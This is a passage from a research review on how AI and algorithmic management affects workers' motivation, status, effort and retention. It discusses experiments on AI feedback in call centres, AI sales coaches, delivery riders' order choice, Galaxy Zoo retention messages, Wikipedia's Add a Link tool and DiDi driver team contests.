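The experiment took about 40 minutes. Workers first answered questions about their motivation before they had received any grade, and the last grade came too late to affect any of their answers. Only two sets of answers per worker could therefore reflect a reaction to the grades, too few to show whether people become resigned or angry as they receive more grades.

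The workers also could not talk to each other, so someone who got 20 cents three times in a row could not find out that nearly half the grades from human managers paid 50 cents. Dong and colleagues switched off messages between human managers and workers too, to keep the comparison with AI fair, and they acknowledge that workers had no chance to organise. Their result therefore applies best to isolated workers who cannot compare their pay. The workers in the study were also young (26 on average) and 70% male.

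### Why the decision-tree AI did lower motivation

Under the decision-tree AI, almost half of all grades paid nothing, about twice the share under human managers. Workers found this less fair, though how fair they found it still depended on whether the grade matched their own opinion of their skill. Dong and colleagues say the reaction may be due to the severity of the cuts, differences in how the program judged the work, or both. The experiment cannot separate the two because they changed together. Severity seems a good candidate, because the rule-based AI mostly withheld a prize while the decision-tree AI often withheld the whole bonus.

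Unfairness may not fully explain the drop in motivation. Workers who felt fairly treated in one round tended to be more motivated in the next, but this link was much weaker under the decision-tree AI. People who keep earning nothing may decide that trying is pointless.

### Losses that pay and output do not show

Workers can also lose status when an AI manages them. Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic management diminishes status*, ran five preregistered studies, publishing their plans before collecting data. In one, 229 Americans with full-time jobs imagined that an AI had replaced their boss, and they expected other people to respect them less. Two further studies suggested that this is because people assume software can manage only simple work, and so infer that anyone it manages has a simple job.

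The last study used a working AI manager. About 200 people thought up names for a coffee shop, received feedback and tried again for a possible $1 bonus. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote all the feedback, which arrived after a 20-second wait that made it seem a person might be typing. The researchers told some participants that their manager was a person and others that it was an algorithm. Those told it was an algorithm felt the company saw them as having lower status (3.17 against 3.63, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations) and felt less respectfully treated. Because GPT-3 wrote the feedback for both groups, the label must have caused the difference. People also trusted the algorithm less beforehand, but after working with it the gap in trust was no longer significant, while the gap in status remained. The status gap might be smaller today, since language models far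 more capable than GPT-3 have given people reason to think that software can manage complex work.

If labelling a manager as AI causes the harm, an employer has a motive to hide the label. In *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) found that telling employees at a real firm about the AI offset some of its value. But hiding the source would fail the test of whether a tactic still works once the worker knows about it.

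Workers managed by an algorithm may also become less helpful to each other. Armin Granulo of the Technical University of Munich and three colleagues paid about 1,000 gig workers to write slogans for a German van-rental company, and randomly assigned an algorithm or a person to guide and evaluate them. Their paper, *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), reports that the two groups wrote equally good slogans. But when asked afterward for tips to pass on to others, the workers under the algorithm offered about 20% less advice, and it was of lower quality.

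In a separate study with imagined workplaces, Granulo and colleagues found that people's wish to help fell when an algorithm evaluated workers but not when it planned their schedules. It fell even when a human manager used the algorithm and stayed in charge. In their survey of transport and logistics workers, the effect was weaker among those who regularly spent time with colleagues, although a survey cannot establish that this contact protected them.

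### When people put in less effort

Output can suffer too. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) asked 1,491 American volunteers to write messages raising money for a food bank. They told some volunteers that an AI would evaluate their message and others that a group of people would. They also offered some volunteers a bonus for quality. They timed the writing without telling the volunteers, and it usually took about five minutes.

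Among volunteers with below-average commitment to fighting hunger, those facing an AI evaluator wrote for 36 to 40 seconds (12 to 14%) less than those facing a human. More committed volunteers wrote for just as long with either evaluator. A bonus increased writing time by about 42 seconds with human evaluators and 26 seconds with the AI, so it did not make up for the AI's effect. Volunteers facing the AI wrote only slightly worse messages, and only when there was no bonus.

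These volunteers mainly doubted that an AI could tell a good message from a bad one, and this doubt explained more of the lost effort than concerns about fairness did. Abel and colleagues told one group, truthfully, that the AI would look for sympathy and emotional impact, as a person might. That group believed this but did not think any better of the evaluation or write for longer. People may have reacted more calmly in Minecraft partly because a program can obviously time progress towards a pickaxe.

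In Strobel's experiment, workers chose to put in less effort when bonuses were awarded automatically than when a manager decided, even though they rated the two processes as equally fair and trustworthy. Workers chose their effort, at a cost to themselves, in the hope of a bonus. In one version, the manager saw the result and then decided whether to award the bonus. In the other, the manager had to set the criteria in advance for an automated process. Workers expected the automated process to require a different level of performance, which seems to explain more of the drop in effort than perceived fairness or trust does. An employer who watches only for complaints of unfairness could miss such a drop.

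The results are weaker when the manager's task is to set a minimum output. In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) paired 244 workers with managers for five rounds of a dull task, moving sliders on a screen to their midpoints. In some rounds, workers earned nothing unless they reached a minimum. Either the manager or a program choosing at random decided whether to impose it. Workers did more when a human imposed a minimum than when a human did not, but a minimum imposed by the program made no difference.

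This is weak evidence that people work harder for human bosses. Workers who faced a minimum did about equally well whether a person or the program imposed it, and the difference between the two reactions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The managers also chose when to impose a minimum, so that part of the comparison was not random. Workers in the program group felt more exhausted, and a minimum from either source made workers less likely to trust their manager with money afterwards.

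### Dislike in principle, little difference in practice

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) surveyed 488 people in the UK for *Toward human-centered AI management* and found that 66% disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, about twice the share who objected to AI assistants or co-workers. Respondents who expected to lose autonomy or have no way to appeal were especially unwilling to accept AI managers.

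The researchers then ran an online field experiment with 504 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker filled in a 100-question personality test, knowing that either an algorithm or a researcher would judge whether they had taken it seriously and deserved a $1.30 bonus. About 64% of each group answered seriously, according to a standard check of their answers. The groups also reported similar effort, enjoyment, nervousness and autonomy.

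The next day, the researchers deliberately gave the wrong verdict to half of the workers who returned. Conscientious workers who lost their bonus this way felt badly treated, about equally whether they blamed an algorithm or a person. The researchers later told them the truth and paid them. So the muted reaction to AI seen in Minecraft does not always occur. This may be because someone who has carefully answered 100 questions knows that a verdict of "unserious" is wrong, whereas a Minecraft player might accept that they are only average.

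Dong and colleagues argue that surveys exaggerate people's reactions because respondents underestimate how well they will adapt and have mostly read bad news about AI managers. That is plausible, but the survey and the experiment asked different people different questions. Losing a human boss is a much bigger change than having an algorithm check one test. Someone might work normally for 15 minutes under an algorithm and still be right to worry about having nobody to appeal to when it gets her hours wrong. Dong and colleagues also warn that finding no difference does not justify managing people by AI without telling them.

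### When workers have a say

Unlike the Minecraft workers, Wikipedia's volunteers could object when developers proposed ClueBot, a program that removes vandalism, in 2010. ClueBot caught about 70% of the edits identified as vandalism, but it also evaluated and sometimes overruled legitimate contributors. *The rise of the bot boss* (Marquardt Hill, 2026) describes a study in *MIS Quarterly* in which Nadine Ostern, Jason Thatcher and colleagues analysed weeks of public debate about the program. Contributors complained to the committee that decided what bots could do. The developers then refined ClueBot's rules, limited its authority and set up formal ways to challenge its decisions, and its error rate fell. The study shows people resisting a program that judged their edits when they had a place to discuss it and someone to complain to. Because it was a case study, it cannot show how they would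 have reacted to human moderators with the same powers.

Workers can also have a say before their employer installs a system. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports an OECD experiment in three German manufacturing firms. Workers, managers and members of works councils (elected bodies that represent employees) took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system whose design could be changed to favour productivity or job quality. After consulting each other, they agreed on a design they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

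These results are encouraging, but they rest on participants' own judgments of productivity and job quality in a simulation. Milanez calls for studies with more people, sectors and countries. German works councils also have an established role in such decisions, while delivery riders who have never met their colleagues have nothing comparable. The experiment still suggests that some harms of algorithmic management come from choices a firm can change without giving up the software.

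### What short experiments can say about staying

Only two of these experiments followed people beyond a single session. On Mechanical Turk, 73.7% of workers with an algorithmic manager came back the next day, compared with 70.2% of those with a human manager. With groups of this size, the true effect could be anything from about 4 percentage points fewer workers returning to 11 points more. Workers came back to learn their verdict, so the verdict could not have affected whether they returned. After learning it, the two groups were about equally willing to do a similar task again.

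Abel and colleagues contacted their volunteers after a week, told them how evaluators had rated their messages and invited them to write a slogan without pay. Volunteers with a poor rating put less effort into the slogan if the rating came from an AI rather than a person, though the difference was clear only among those who had not been offered a bonus for the first task. There was no such difference among volunteers with good ratings. This hints that criticism from an AI could weaken people's commitment, but effort on a slogan is weak evidence of whether they would quit a job.

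These experiments isolate first reactions well. They show, for example, that a label alone can lower someone's sense of status, which would be hard to learn from a company's resignation records. But people leave jobs for reasons that take time to develop. An intermediate grade may seem reasonable in the first week. After a year of them, a worker may realise that nothing she does will earn the top grade, and hear that colleagues with a human manager get it regularly. Even then, she might stay in a job she has come to dislike, because she has rent to pay and may have no better offer.

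Experiments that assign managers to people who have already signed up also miss those who would never apply. In one of Jago and colleagues' studies, people felt worse about remote jobs run mainly by algorithms, partly because they expected lower status. If such people avoid these jobs, those who take them will be more tolerant, and a low quit rate will be weak evidence of how most people would react. To find out, an employer would have to randomly assign whole teams to human or AI evaluation, announce it in the job advertisement, let people compare their ratings, and record who applied and who was still there a year later.

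## Workplace trials of AI feedback, coaching and suggested tasks

Few employers would agree to a trial like that, but several have tested AI feedback on staff doing their normal jobs. Most of these trials involve software that helps people do their work better, so they are the closest available evidence on whether software can support workers' competence. They mainly measured output over a few weeks and provide much less evidence on whether people stayed in the job or felt better in it.

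### Feedback with a true or false label

Tong and colleagues analysed a month-long experiment with 265 new staff in the call centre of a large financial company in Asia. The company lends people about $2,000 at a time for phones, televisions and furniture, and the call centre chases late payments. The staff were all aged 18 to 22 and on probation, and each made 100 calls a day to a random list of debtors. Every day they got an email that highlighted mistakes, such as vague information or insults, in five of the previous day's calls and suggested better wording.

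Software wrote the emails for half the staff and experienced managers wrote them for the other half. Separately, the company chose at random whether to tell each worker that the author was software or a manager, so about half of them were misinformed. The managers did not know which workers would think software had written their emails, so they could not adjust their effort. The table shows how much the average worker in each group collected per day, in local currency.

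| Author of the feedback | Company said "AI" | Company said "a manager" | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 11,212 | 11,882 | −5.6% |
| Manager | 9,994 | 10,489 | −4.7% |
| Effect of AI authorship | +12.2% | +13.3% | |

Across the groups, AI-written feedback raised collections by 12.9%, while believing that an AI had written it lowered them by 5.4%. An ordinary trial would have compared only the two groups that knew the true source of their feedback. It would have shown collections 6.9% higher with AI feedback, but not whether that feedback was slightly better than the managers' or much better but unwelcome.

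The AI's feedback was more thorough than the managers', though both drew on the same number of calls. The AI pointed out about 24 mistakes per email, compared with the managers' 11, and offered nearly two corrections per mistake, compared with just over one. The company left promotions and dismissals to its human resources department, so the emails were closer to informational feedback than to a score that controls someone's pay. Workers might be less receptive to software that both coaches and disciplines them.

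A worker's earlier collections, who wrote the feedback and a few background details together account for 96% of the variation in what workers collected. That is surprisingly high for a job that depends on whether strangers pay their debts. Tong and colleagues cannot release the full data because of a confidentiality agreement, so repeating the experiment at another company would be valuable.

### Why tenure mattered

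Staff who thought an AI was assessing them trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. The AI label reduced collections by about 800 a day among staff who had been there for up to three months, but had no clear effect among those who had been there for four months or more. Tong and colleagues suggest that longer-serving staff, who in this call centre include people with only six months' experience, have contacts in the company and feel safer.

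However, researchers can't randomly assign how long people have worked somewhere. Many people leave call centres quickly, so those who last four months may have been more confident or better at the job from the start.

Tong and colleagues advise companies to consider AI feedback for experienced staff and human feedback for new ones, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. Feedback written by AI rather than a manager raised collections by about 1,400 a day on average. If the newest staff, who have the most to learn, gained as much as everyone else, they would still have collected about 600 more with openly labelled AI feedback than with a manager's.

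### Which sellers gain from an AI coach

In *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents* (2021), Luo, Qin and colleagues tested AI coaches on financial sales agents in three randomised trials at two companies. In the first, 429 agents received either an AI coach or a human one. Agents in the middle of the sales ranking gained the most from the AI coach, while those at the top and bottom gained little.

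*Coaching Sales Agents?* (2020), the researchers' own summary, explains the results at each end of the ranking differently. The AI gave the weakest agents more feedback than they could absorb, and the strongest agents disliked taking advice from software. The second trial tested the first explanation on 100 other low-ranked agents, whose performance improved substantially when the AI gave them less feedback.

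It is unclear why the debt collectors could cope with emails that pointed out about 24 mistakes a day. Possibly it helped that they could reread the written feedback. They were also new, and people still learning a job may react differently from experienced workers who still perform near the bottom.

The third trial involved 451 agents from the top and bottom of the ranking. Some had an AI coach, some had a human coach, and some had a manager who passed on the AI's feedback. Both the strongest and the weakest agents performed best with this third arrangement, and the weakest improved more. Luo and colleagues credit the managers' communication skills. The managers may also have helped by leaving out some of the feedback, since the weakest agents had already done better with less. The arrangement takes up managers' time, which companies hope to save by buying an AI coach.

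A separate randomised trial, *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence Feedback for Worker Productivity* (2024), studied an AI supervisor that collected data on sales staff's behaviour and gave them feedback. The lowest-ranked staff became more productive because they sold more effectively and dealt with customers more efficiently. The highest-ranked staff became less productive, largely because they dealt with customers less efficiently.

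The two sets of results on weak sellers can both be right, because an AI may help them and still do no better than a good human coach. Neither set shows top sellers gaining much from AI feedback alone. An employer who looked only at average sales could miss the harm to its best sellers, who could also most easily find another job. The employer would not see the problem in its sales figures until those sellers had left.

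*How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* offers weaker evidence, because the company it studied introduced its AI tool in stages without randomising who got it. The tool, which assessed call-centre agents to guide their training, shortened calls by an estimated 10%. The gains were largest among newer agents, who put customers on hold for less time. Longer-serving agents improved more in how they spoke to customers. Customer satisfaction rose slightly, which suggests that agents were not simply rushing customers off the phone.

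### Letting riders choose their orders

Feedback leaves decisions about the work to the worker, but delivery apps often make those decisions themselves. Nakyung Kyung's *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?* describes a randomised trial with one of Asia's largest unions of delivery riders. All the riders used the area's largest food-delivery app by market share. In one group, an algorithm assigned the orders and riders had no say. A second group chose from a list that the AI recommended, and a third worked without the algorithm.

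Riders who chose from the list took longer over deliveries than those who had no say, but made more profit for the distance they travelled. They also reported a stronger sense of proficiency and autonomy than either other group. Self-determination theory would predict that choice increases autonomy. The more surprising result is that riders with a recommended list felt more autonomous than riders with no algorithm at all, perhaps because a short list of good options is easier to choose from than everything on offer.

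Profit per kilometre can rise while hourly pay falls. Suppose a rider covers 10 kilometres in an hour at €1.20 per kilometre and earns €12. If she picks better orders at €1.40 per kilometre but covers only 8 kilometres, she earns €11.20. She might still prefer the second hour, because it is less tiring and uses less fuel, but Kyung's two measures do not show that riders' hourly income rose.

As with drivers' bonuses, the benefit might also shrink if everyone had it, because somebody would still have to take the long trip up the hill for a small fee. A platform could preserve the choice by raising the fee for orders that nobody wants, but this would cost the platform money.

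### Predicting when a volunteer will stop

Paid workers may put up with a bad manager because they need the money, but volunteers can leave without losing income, so trials with volunteers are a useful test of whether messages alone can keep people working. At Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers classify pictures of galaxies for astronomers, more than 30% of people classify fewer than ten and most never come back for a second session.

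Segal, Gal and colleagues, in *Intervention Strategies for Increasing Engagement in Crowdsourcing* (2016), built a program that estimated the chance that a volunteer would leave within the next five minutes. It used 16 facts about the volunteer's activity, such as the usual length of their sessions and the time they spent on each picture. When the estimate was above 50%, the program could show one of three messages. One told volunteers that they had been extremely helpful and asked them not to stop yet. Another pointed them to the project's discussion forum, and the third reassured them that they need not worry about mistakes. Volunteers saw at most one message per session, for up to 15 seconds, and could opt out of further messages.

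The researchers randomly divided 3,377 volunteers into seven groups. Three groups could get one of the messages when the program expected them to leave, three could get one at a random time, and one got none. The "helpful" message worked when the program timed it, and volunteers in that group classified 19.6% more galaxies than those who got the same message at random times. The other two messages had no clear effect, and none of the three worked when sent at random times.

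But the volunteers did not stay any longer, even within a single session. Those without messages spent an average of 871 seconds (about 14.5 minutes) on the site, and no other group exceeded that. After the well-timed "helpful" message, which asked them not to stop, people produced more because they worked faster, taking 26 seconds per picture compared with 33.5 in the group without messages. Their answers agreed with earlier volunteers' answers about as well as before.

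One success among several comparisons can be luck, but the researchers then tried the "helpful" message on 1,290 more volunteers, varying how sure the program had to be that someone was leaving before sending it. All three versions did better than no message, and the version with a 50% threshold did best.

### Teaching a program to pick the message

The same team next let a program learn both when to intervene and which message to use. In *Optimizing Interventions via Offline Policy Evaluation* (2018), Segal, Gal and colleagues trained it on records of messages that volunteers had received at random times. It calculates the value of sending a message as

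value = 1 + r₁ + 0.95·r₂ + 0.95²·r₃ + …

where r₁ is 1 if the volunteer classifies another galaxy after the message and 0 if she does not, r₂ is the same for the galaxy after that, and so on. The program averages this over past volunteers in a similar situation. Galaxies further in the future count for a little less. Since it may send only one message per session, it compares this value with the value of waiting.

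The calculation covers only the current session, so a message that got someone to classify ten more galaxies today but put her off coming back tomorrow would count as a success. The formula also doesn't account for whether she enjoyed herself, which matters in a project that people join for pleasure.

Segal and colleagues tried the program on a new set of 3,383 volunteers in 2017 and reported 69% more classifications than with the earlier method. That figure is probably too high. The comparison left out everyone who had received no message and, for the new program, people who had received only the "helpful" message. The program chose messages based on what volunteers were doing. In one situation the paper describes, it sent the reassuring message to productive volunteers who were unlikely to leave. Counting only people who got such messages can therefore select those who would have classified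 more galaxies anyway. Comparing everyone the researchers had randomly assigned would have avoided this problem.

The paper ends with a warning about using such methods for financial or political gain. A delivery company could use almost the same method, with orders in place of galaxies. Riders who relied on the app to pay their rent would find the messages harder to ignore.

### First edits on Wikipedia

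Wikipedia has tried giving new volunteers an easy task called "Add a Link", which takes them step by step through adding links suggested by machine learning to an article. *2021 Add a Link Experiment Analysis* (2021), from the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reports a randomised trial covering 130,179 new accounts in ten languages. One group saw the usual site, a second got a page of suggested tasks in which they had to find and add the links themselves, and a third got the same page with the machine-assisted version. In the table, a successful edit is one that nobody reversed within 48 hours.

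| Outcome | Usual site | Ordinary link task | Add a Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a successful first edit within a day | 20.7% | 22.0% | 24.2% |
| Returned on another day within two weeks and made another successful edit | 2.9% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Successful edits per 1,000 newcomers in two weeks | 319 | no clear difference from usual site | 378 |
| Share of edits that others reversed | 26.7% | no clear difference from usual site | 23.8% |

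Out of every 1,000 newcomers, Add a Link led about 35 more to make a successful first edit and about five more to return. In both the usual group and the Add a Link group, the number who returned was about 14% of the number who had started successfully. The tool seems to have helped more people begin without making those who began any more likely to continue. The Wikimedia Foundation reached a similar conclusion after finding that the difference in retention disappeared when it accounted for how much people did on their first day.

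A later trial on English Wikipedia had an even more lopsided result. The Wikimedia Foundation found that, among people using the mobile website, Add a Link increased successful first edits by 33.7% but retention by only 3.7%. If both figures cover the same newcomers, those who started with the feature were less likely to come back than those who started without it. That could happen if an easy first task attracts people with little interest in a second one.

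Suggested tasks don't suit everyone. In *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage*, Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues (2023) tested a page that offered newcomers tasks, help and an experienced mentor on 27 Wikipedias, and found only modest gains. The Wikimedia Foundation's own review, *Document past interventions' impact on constructive activation*, reports a 1% increase in the odds of a first edit across 244,060 accounts. People who had signed up to read became more likely to edit, but those who signed up in the middle of an edit became less likely to complete a successful one, perhaps because the page distracted them.

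According to the same review, welcome emails barely changed the share of successful first edits (19.9% compared with 19.8%). Contact with other people may help more. Warncke-Wang and colleagues cite an earlier controlled experiment in which invitations to the Teahouse, a friendly forum where experienced editors answer questions, increased retention on English Wikipedia. This fits the idea that relatedness helps people stay, though the forum also gave them practical help.

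The Wikimedia Foundation acknowledges that Add a Link creates extra work for the experienced volunteers who check new edits. Some of them check these edits less closely because they are usually acceptable, so the fall in reversals may partly reflect lighter checking. When the foundation gave the tool to all new accounts on English Wikipedia in September 2025, the share of newer editors' edits that survived rose from 82.9% to 83.7%. But the foundation's *Product Analytics* review notes that this compares one month with another, and something else may have changed in between.

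### A factory trial that counts quits

The paid trials above measured output, and a month is too short to learn much about quitting. No employee or manager in the debt-collection experiment left while it was running. A trial in China is designed to study quitting. It covers about 2,600 new recruits at an earphone factory that has trouble keeping staff, according to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for experiments.

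The researchers planned to randomise recruits twice. At the hiring stage, one group goes through the usual process, a second also watches a frank video about factory life, including the shifts and the ban on phones, and a third gets the video plus details of the extra pay for particular positions and for staying longer. The second randomisation determines how the factory assigns each recruit's task: at random, on the advice of an algorithm that predicts how long the person will stay and how productive they will be, or after the manager has seen which tasks the person would like.

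The main outcomes include whether each worker is still at the factory after 7, 14, 30 and 90 days, along with productivity, attendance and overtime. The researchers also plan to measure job satisfaction, which could show whether an algorithm keeps people by giving them work they like or only by putting them in jobs that similar workers seldom leave. If asking workers what they want works as well, the factory may not need the algorithm's predictions.

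Until March 2026, the plan was to compare the algorithm's assignments with those managers made in their usual way, by things like arrival order, gender and apparent energy. A revision that month replaced the managers' assignments with random ones, so the trial can now show whether the algorithm does better than random assignment, but it no longer directly tests whether it does better than a manager. The plan also treats working extra hours as a sign of engagement and motivation, though someone may work overtime because she has debts and the basic wage is too low.

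The factory was due to finish the assignments on 1 May 2026, so the last recruits would have reached 90 days by the end of July. The registry entry dates from March and contains no results.

### Did anyone learn?

If AI feedback teaches people something, their performance should hold up after the feedback stops. None of these trials tested this by taking the tool away from a random half of its users and following everyone for some months.

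The closest evidence comes from the debt collectors. Tong and colleagues counted the mistakes listed in a worker's feedback emails in the first week but not in the fourth. By this measure, workers with AI feedback corrected 14 to 18 mistakes, and those with managers' feedback corrected five or six. But the AI had pointed out more than twice as many mistakes, so more of them could disappear from the emails. Whoever wrote the feedback, the AI or a manager, also judged the calls in both weeks. Each assessment covered only five calls a day, so some mistakes may have disappeared only because the calls containing them weren't reviewed.

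The higher collections are better evidence that something improved. But some workers may have understood why the suggested wording worked and been able to use it with a different kind of customer, while others may just have repeated it. Researchers cannot tell these workers apart after only a month in which they received suggestions every day, and the difference matters most to someone who leaves for another job.

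A Wikipedia newcomer who has added 20 suggested links may have learned how editing works, or only how to approve a suggestion. One could check whether newcomers who started with the Add a Link feature later did harder tasks, such as finding sources, more often or better than those who started without it.

Well-being gets even less attention. Kyung asked riders about proficiency and autonomy, and Tong and colleagues asked about trust and fear of replacement. These affect how people feel at work, but they leave out stress, sleep, health and life satisfaction. The debt collectors' daily emails, for example, helped them recover more money from people who had fallen behind on payments, but the results don't show whether this made an already difficult job easier or more wearing.

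### Should employers say that it is AI?

In the debt-collection trial, staff who thought their AI-written feedback came from a manager collected 6% more than staff who knew it came from an AI. An employer who cares only about collections therefore seems to have a reason to lie. Tong and colleagues instead want employers to explain what the AI is for and governments to support retraining. But they argue that a disclosure requirement on its own would reduce output and worry workers "without benefiting any stakeholder".

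That is true only if the workers' fears are unfounded. Tong and colleagues treat them as a bias, since this company was using the AI to train people, not replace them. Yet the paper cites a report that a quarter of call-centre operators were already considering AI replacements for their agents. A 20-year-old who learns that software can assess her calls better than an experienced manager may sensibly conclude that it will soon make the calls too. If she starts training for something else, she benefits from knowing about the AI, even if she collects a little less in the meantime.

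The trial also gives an unusually direct test of whether a tactic still works once workers know about it. AI feedback beat a manager's by 13.3% when workers were not told the truth about who wrote it, and by 6.9% when everyone was. About half the gain survived, so an honest employer would still have come out ahead. The experiment ended after a month and could not measure what would happen to trust if staff discovered that the manager who had been writing to them every day did not exist.

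Having a manager deliver the AI's feedback may recover some of the loss. Luo and colleagues' third trial suggests that it does, at least for the strongest and weakest sellers. This approach is honest if the manager explains that software analysed the calls and then discusses the results, but a manager who presents the analysis as her own helps the company hide the AI more convincingly.

Galaxy Zoo faced the same problem with its volunteers. It told them it was trying out a new messaging system. Galaxy Zoo later admitted, in an addition to its *Messaging Test* announcement, that the real aim included measuring how the messages affected participation, and that saying so at the time would have changed the results. When Galaxy Zoo (2018) published the findings on its blog, one volunteer wrote that "we are the 'lab rats' here" and asked why it had taken so long to tell them.

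Galaxy Zoo was more open about a later experiment with messages about machine learning. It announced the experiment in advance, let people withdraw and promised to publish an explanation afterwards. *A new Workflow for Human AI Collaboration in Citizen Science* (2022) describes a study of this kind, in which thousands of volunteers took part and the messages emphasised how people and the machine were working together.

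Announcing an experiment is still different from telling a volunteer, as a message appears, that she is seeing it because software expects her to leave. Researchers could easily test whether this disclosure matters by adding it to the message for a random half of volunteers. If the message worked just as well, there would be no practical reason to hide the prediction. If it stopped working, that would suggest the extra classifications had depended on volunteers not knowing why they were thanked at that moment.

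## Workplace trials of team contests, rankings and games

Galaxy Zoo sent messages to influence individual volunteers, but employers can also get workers to influence each other by putting them in teams, ranking them or turning sales into a game. DiDi tested teams and rankings on about 30,000 drivers, then used records of half a million drivers to train a model that predicts who will respond. This research measured revenue and, to a lesser extent, working time. It provides much less evidence about whether the drivers were better off.

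### Teams of seven in Dongguan

DiDi's drivers work alone, and many gradually stop driving. *Putting Teams into the Gig Economy* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether belonging to a team would keep them driving. In August 2017, DiDi texted 24,000 active drivers in the southern Chinese city of Dongguan, offering them new friends and a chance to win money, and 2,343 signed up. The researchers randomly assigned 1,750 of them to 250 teams and left another 350 to drive as usual. Some teams grouped drivers from the same province or age group, some grouped drivers with similar or deliberately mixed work records, and the rest were formed at random.

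Each team had a captain, who had to contact the other members and collect the last three digits of their number plates, mainly to get them talking. The team then competed against a rival with a similar record on five alternate days. Each driver tried to complete more trips than the rival team's driver of the same rank, from the busiest to the seventh busiest. In one version, each driver who beat his opponent won 30 yuan (about $4.50). In another, every member of a team won 30 yuan if the team won at least four of the seven matches. A mixed version paid 15 yuan for each kind of win.

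On contest days, drivers in teams worked 46 minutes longer than the control group and brought in 35 yuan more, or 12%. About half of the revenue gain remained two weeks later, though the evidence for it was weaker. After another two weeks, the difference was only 6 yuan and could easily have been due to chance.

Part of the contest's effect was to slow a decline in revenue. Two weeks after it ended, daily revenue had fallen from its earlier level by 67 yuan in the control group and by about 50 yuan among drivers in teams.

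The control drivers had received a text telling them that they had lost a lottery for places, which could have discouraged them and made the teams look more effective than they were. That was probably not a big problem, since drivers whom DiDi never contacted showed a similar decline. The days off are a bigger concern, because Ai and colleagues compared revenue only on the five contest days. If a driver rested on Monday so that he could drive late on Tuesday, his extra revenue on Tuesday would count as a gain, even if he did no more work over the week.

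### Team spirit or prize money?

If drivers cared only about money, the team prize should have been the weakest incentive. A driver who wins his duel under the individual rule gets 30 yuan. Under the team rule, his duel affects his pay only if the other six split three to three. If each duel is a coin toss, the chance of that is

20 × (1/2)⁶ = 5/16

so winning his duel adds an average of 30 × 5/16 ≈ 9 yuan. Under the mixed rule, it adds 15 + 15 × 5/16 ≈ 20 yuan.

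Among teams from the same province, by contrast, drivers competing for a team prize brought in 42 yuan a day more than those competing for individual prizes, and 68 yuan more than those under the mixed rule. This suggests that some of them were working for their teammates' benefit. But the other four kinds of team showed no clear difference between prizes, and the 42-yuan gap fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

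In 61% of the teams, the captain completed the number-plate task. Drivers in those teams worked 1.2 hours longer on contest days and brought in 19% more revenue, while the other teams showed no clear gain. Talking may not have caused the difference. The researchers could not control which teams talked, and drivers who answered their captain's call may simply have been keener to begin with.

A doctoral dissertation by Hua Chen provides better evidence. In a laboratory contest, teams of strangers tried no harder than individuals, but teams did try harder when people could socialise with potential teammates beforehand. A field experiment among people who already knew each other found higher sales in team contests than in individual ones.

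### Rankings without prizes

Encouraged by the Dongguan results, DiDi held 1,548 team contests in 180 cities in 2018. The contests usually lasted a week and offered cash, and DiDi broke up the teams afterwards. In *Virtual Teams for the Modern Workforce*, Ye, Ai and colleagues (2020) examined what would happen if the teams stayed together without the cash.

Their trial covered 27,790 drivers in Beijing, Taiyuan and Kunming, who formed teams of seven and competed for cash for a week. For the next three weeks there were no prizes, and the researchers randomly assigned each group of five rival teams to one of three displays. Some drivers saw their team's rank among the five and their own rank within the team. Others saw only the ranking within their team, and the control group saw only their own figures. Every driver got a reminder each evening to check the display.

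Drivers who saw a ranking brought in 1.7% more revenue than the control group. The table gives the results by city, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the reported standard errors.

| City | Orders already fulfilled | Team ranking, extra yuan a week | Individual ranking, extra yuan a week | Team ranking, extra days a week three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 90% | 27 (−21 to 75) | 56 (8 to 104) | 0.06 (−0.06 to 0.18) |
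| Taiyuan | 90% | 58 (6 to 111) | 9 (−48 to 65) | 0.33 (0.09 to 0.57) |
| Kunming | 98% | 31 (−28 to 89) | −15 (−69 to 40) | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.25) |
| All three | | 32 (−3 to 67) | 37 (2 to 72) | 0.10 (0.00 to 0.20) |

Neither ranking had a detectable effect in Kunming. Ye and colleagues suggest that drivers there had little room to do more because they were already fulfilling 98% of orders. This is plausible, but three cities are too few to establish it. Team rankings may also have had a similar effect in Kunming and Taiyuan, since the interval for Kunming includes the 58 yuan found in Taiyuan.

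Few gig workers formally quit, so the researchers measured retention as the number of days a driver worked each week. Three months after the trial, drivers who had seen team rankings worked 0.10 more days a week than the control group, or about one extra hour. The effect was clear only in Taiyuan, where the difference was about three hours a week. Ranking drivers within their teams had no lasting effect in any city.

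Self-determination theory and Eisenberger and colleagues disagree about competition. DiDi's trial mildly supports the theory, which expects rivalry between colleagues to do harm, because only competing alongside teammates, not against them, had a lasting effect. In Taiyuan, drivers who had seen only the ranking within their team brought in 6% less than the control group in a later surprise cash contest, though that could be chance. Nobody measured how much the drivers enjoyed driving, which is the main point in dispute.

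Telling teams how they rank may also reduce average productivity. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment by Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul in which it seemed to do so among workers on piece rates.

### Estimating the effect on one driver

By 2018, DiDi had run enough contests to study which drivers responded to them. In *Predicting Individual Treatment Effects of Large-scale Team Competitions in a Ride-sharing Economy* (2020), Ye, Ai and colleagues analysed 520 contests involving 520,611 drivers in 143 cities. About half of the teams found enough members by themselves. DiDi's software randomly put 90% of the remaining drivers into teams and kept the other 10% out as a control group.

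The researchers estimated the contest's effect on each driver with a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (his revenue during − his revenue before) − average change among held-back drivers

Suppose a driver brings in 300 yuan a day before the contest and 350 during it. Over the same period, the held-back drivers slip from an average of 290 to 280, perhaps because of bad weather. His estimated effect is

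(350 − 300) − (280 − 290) = 50 + 10 = 60 yuan a day

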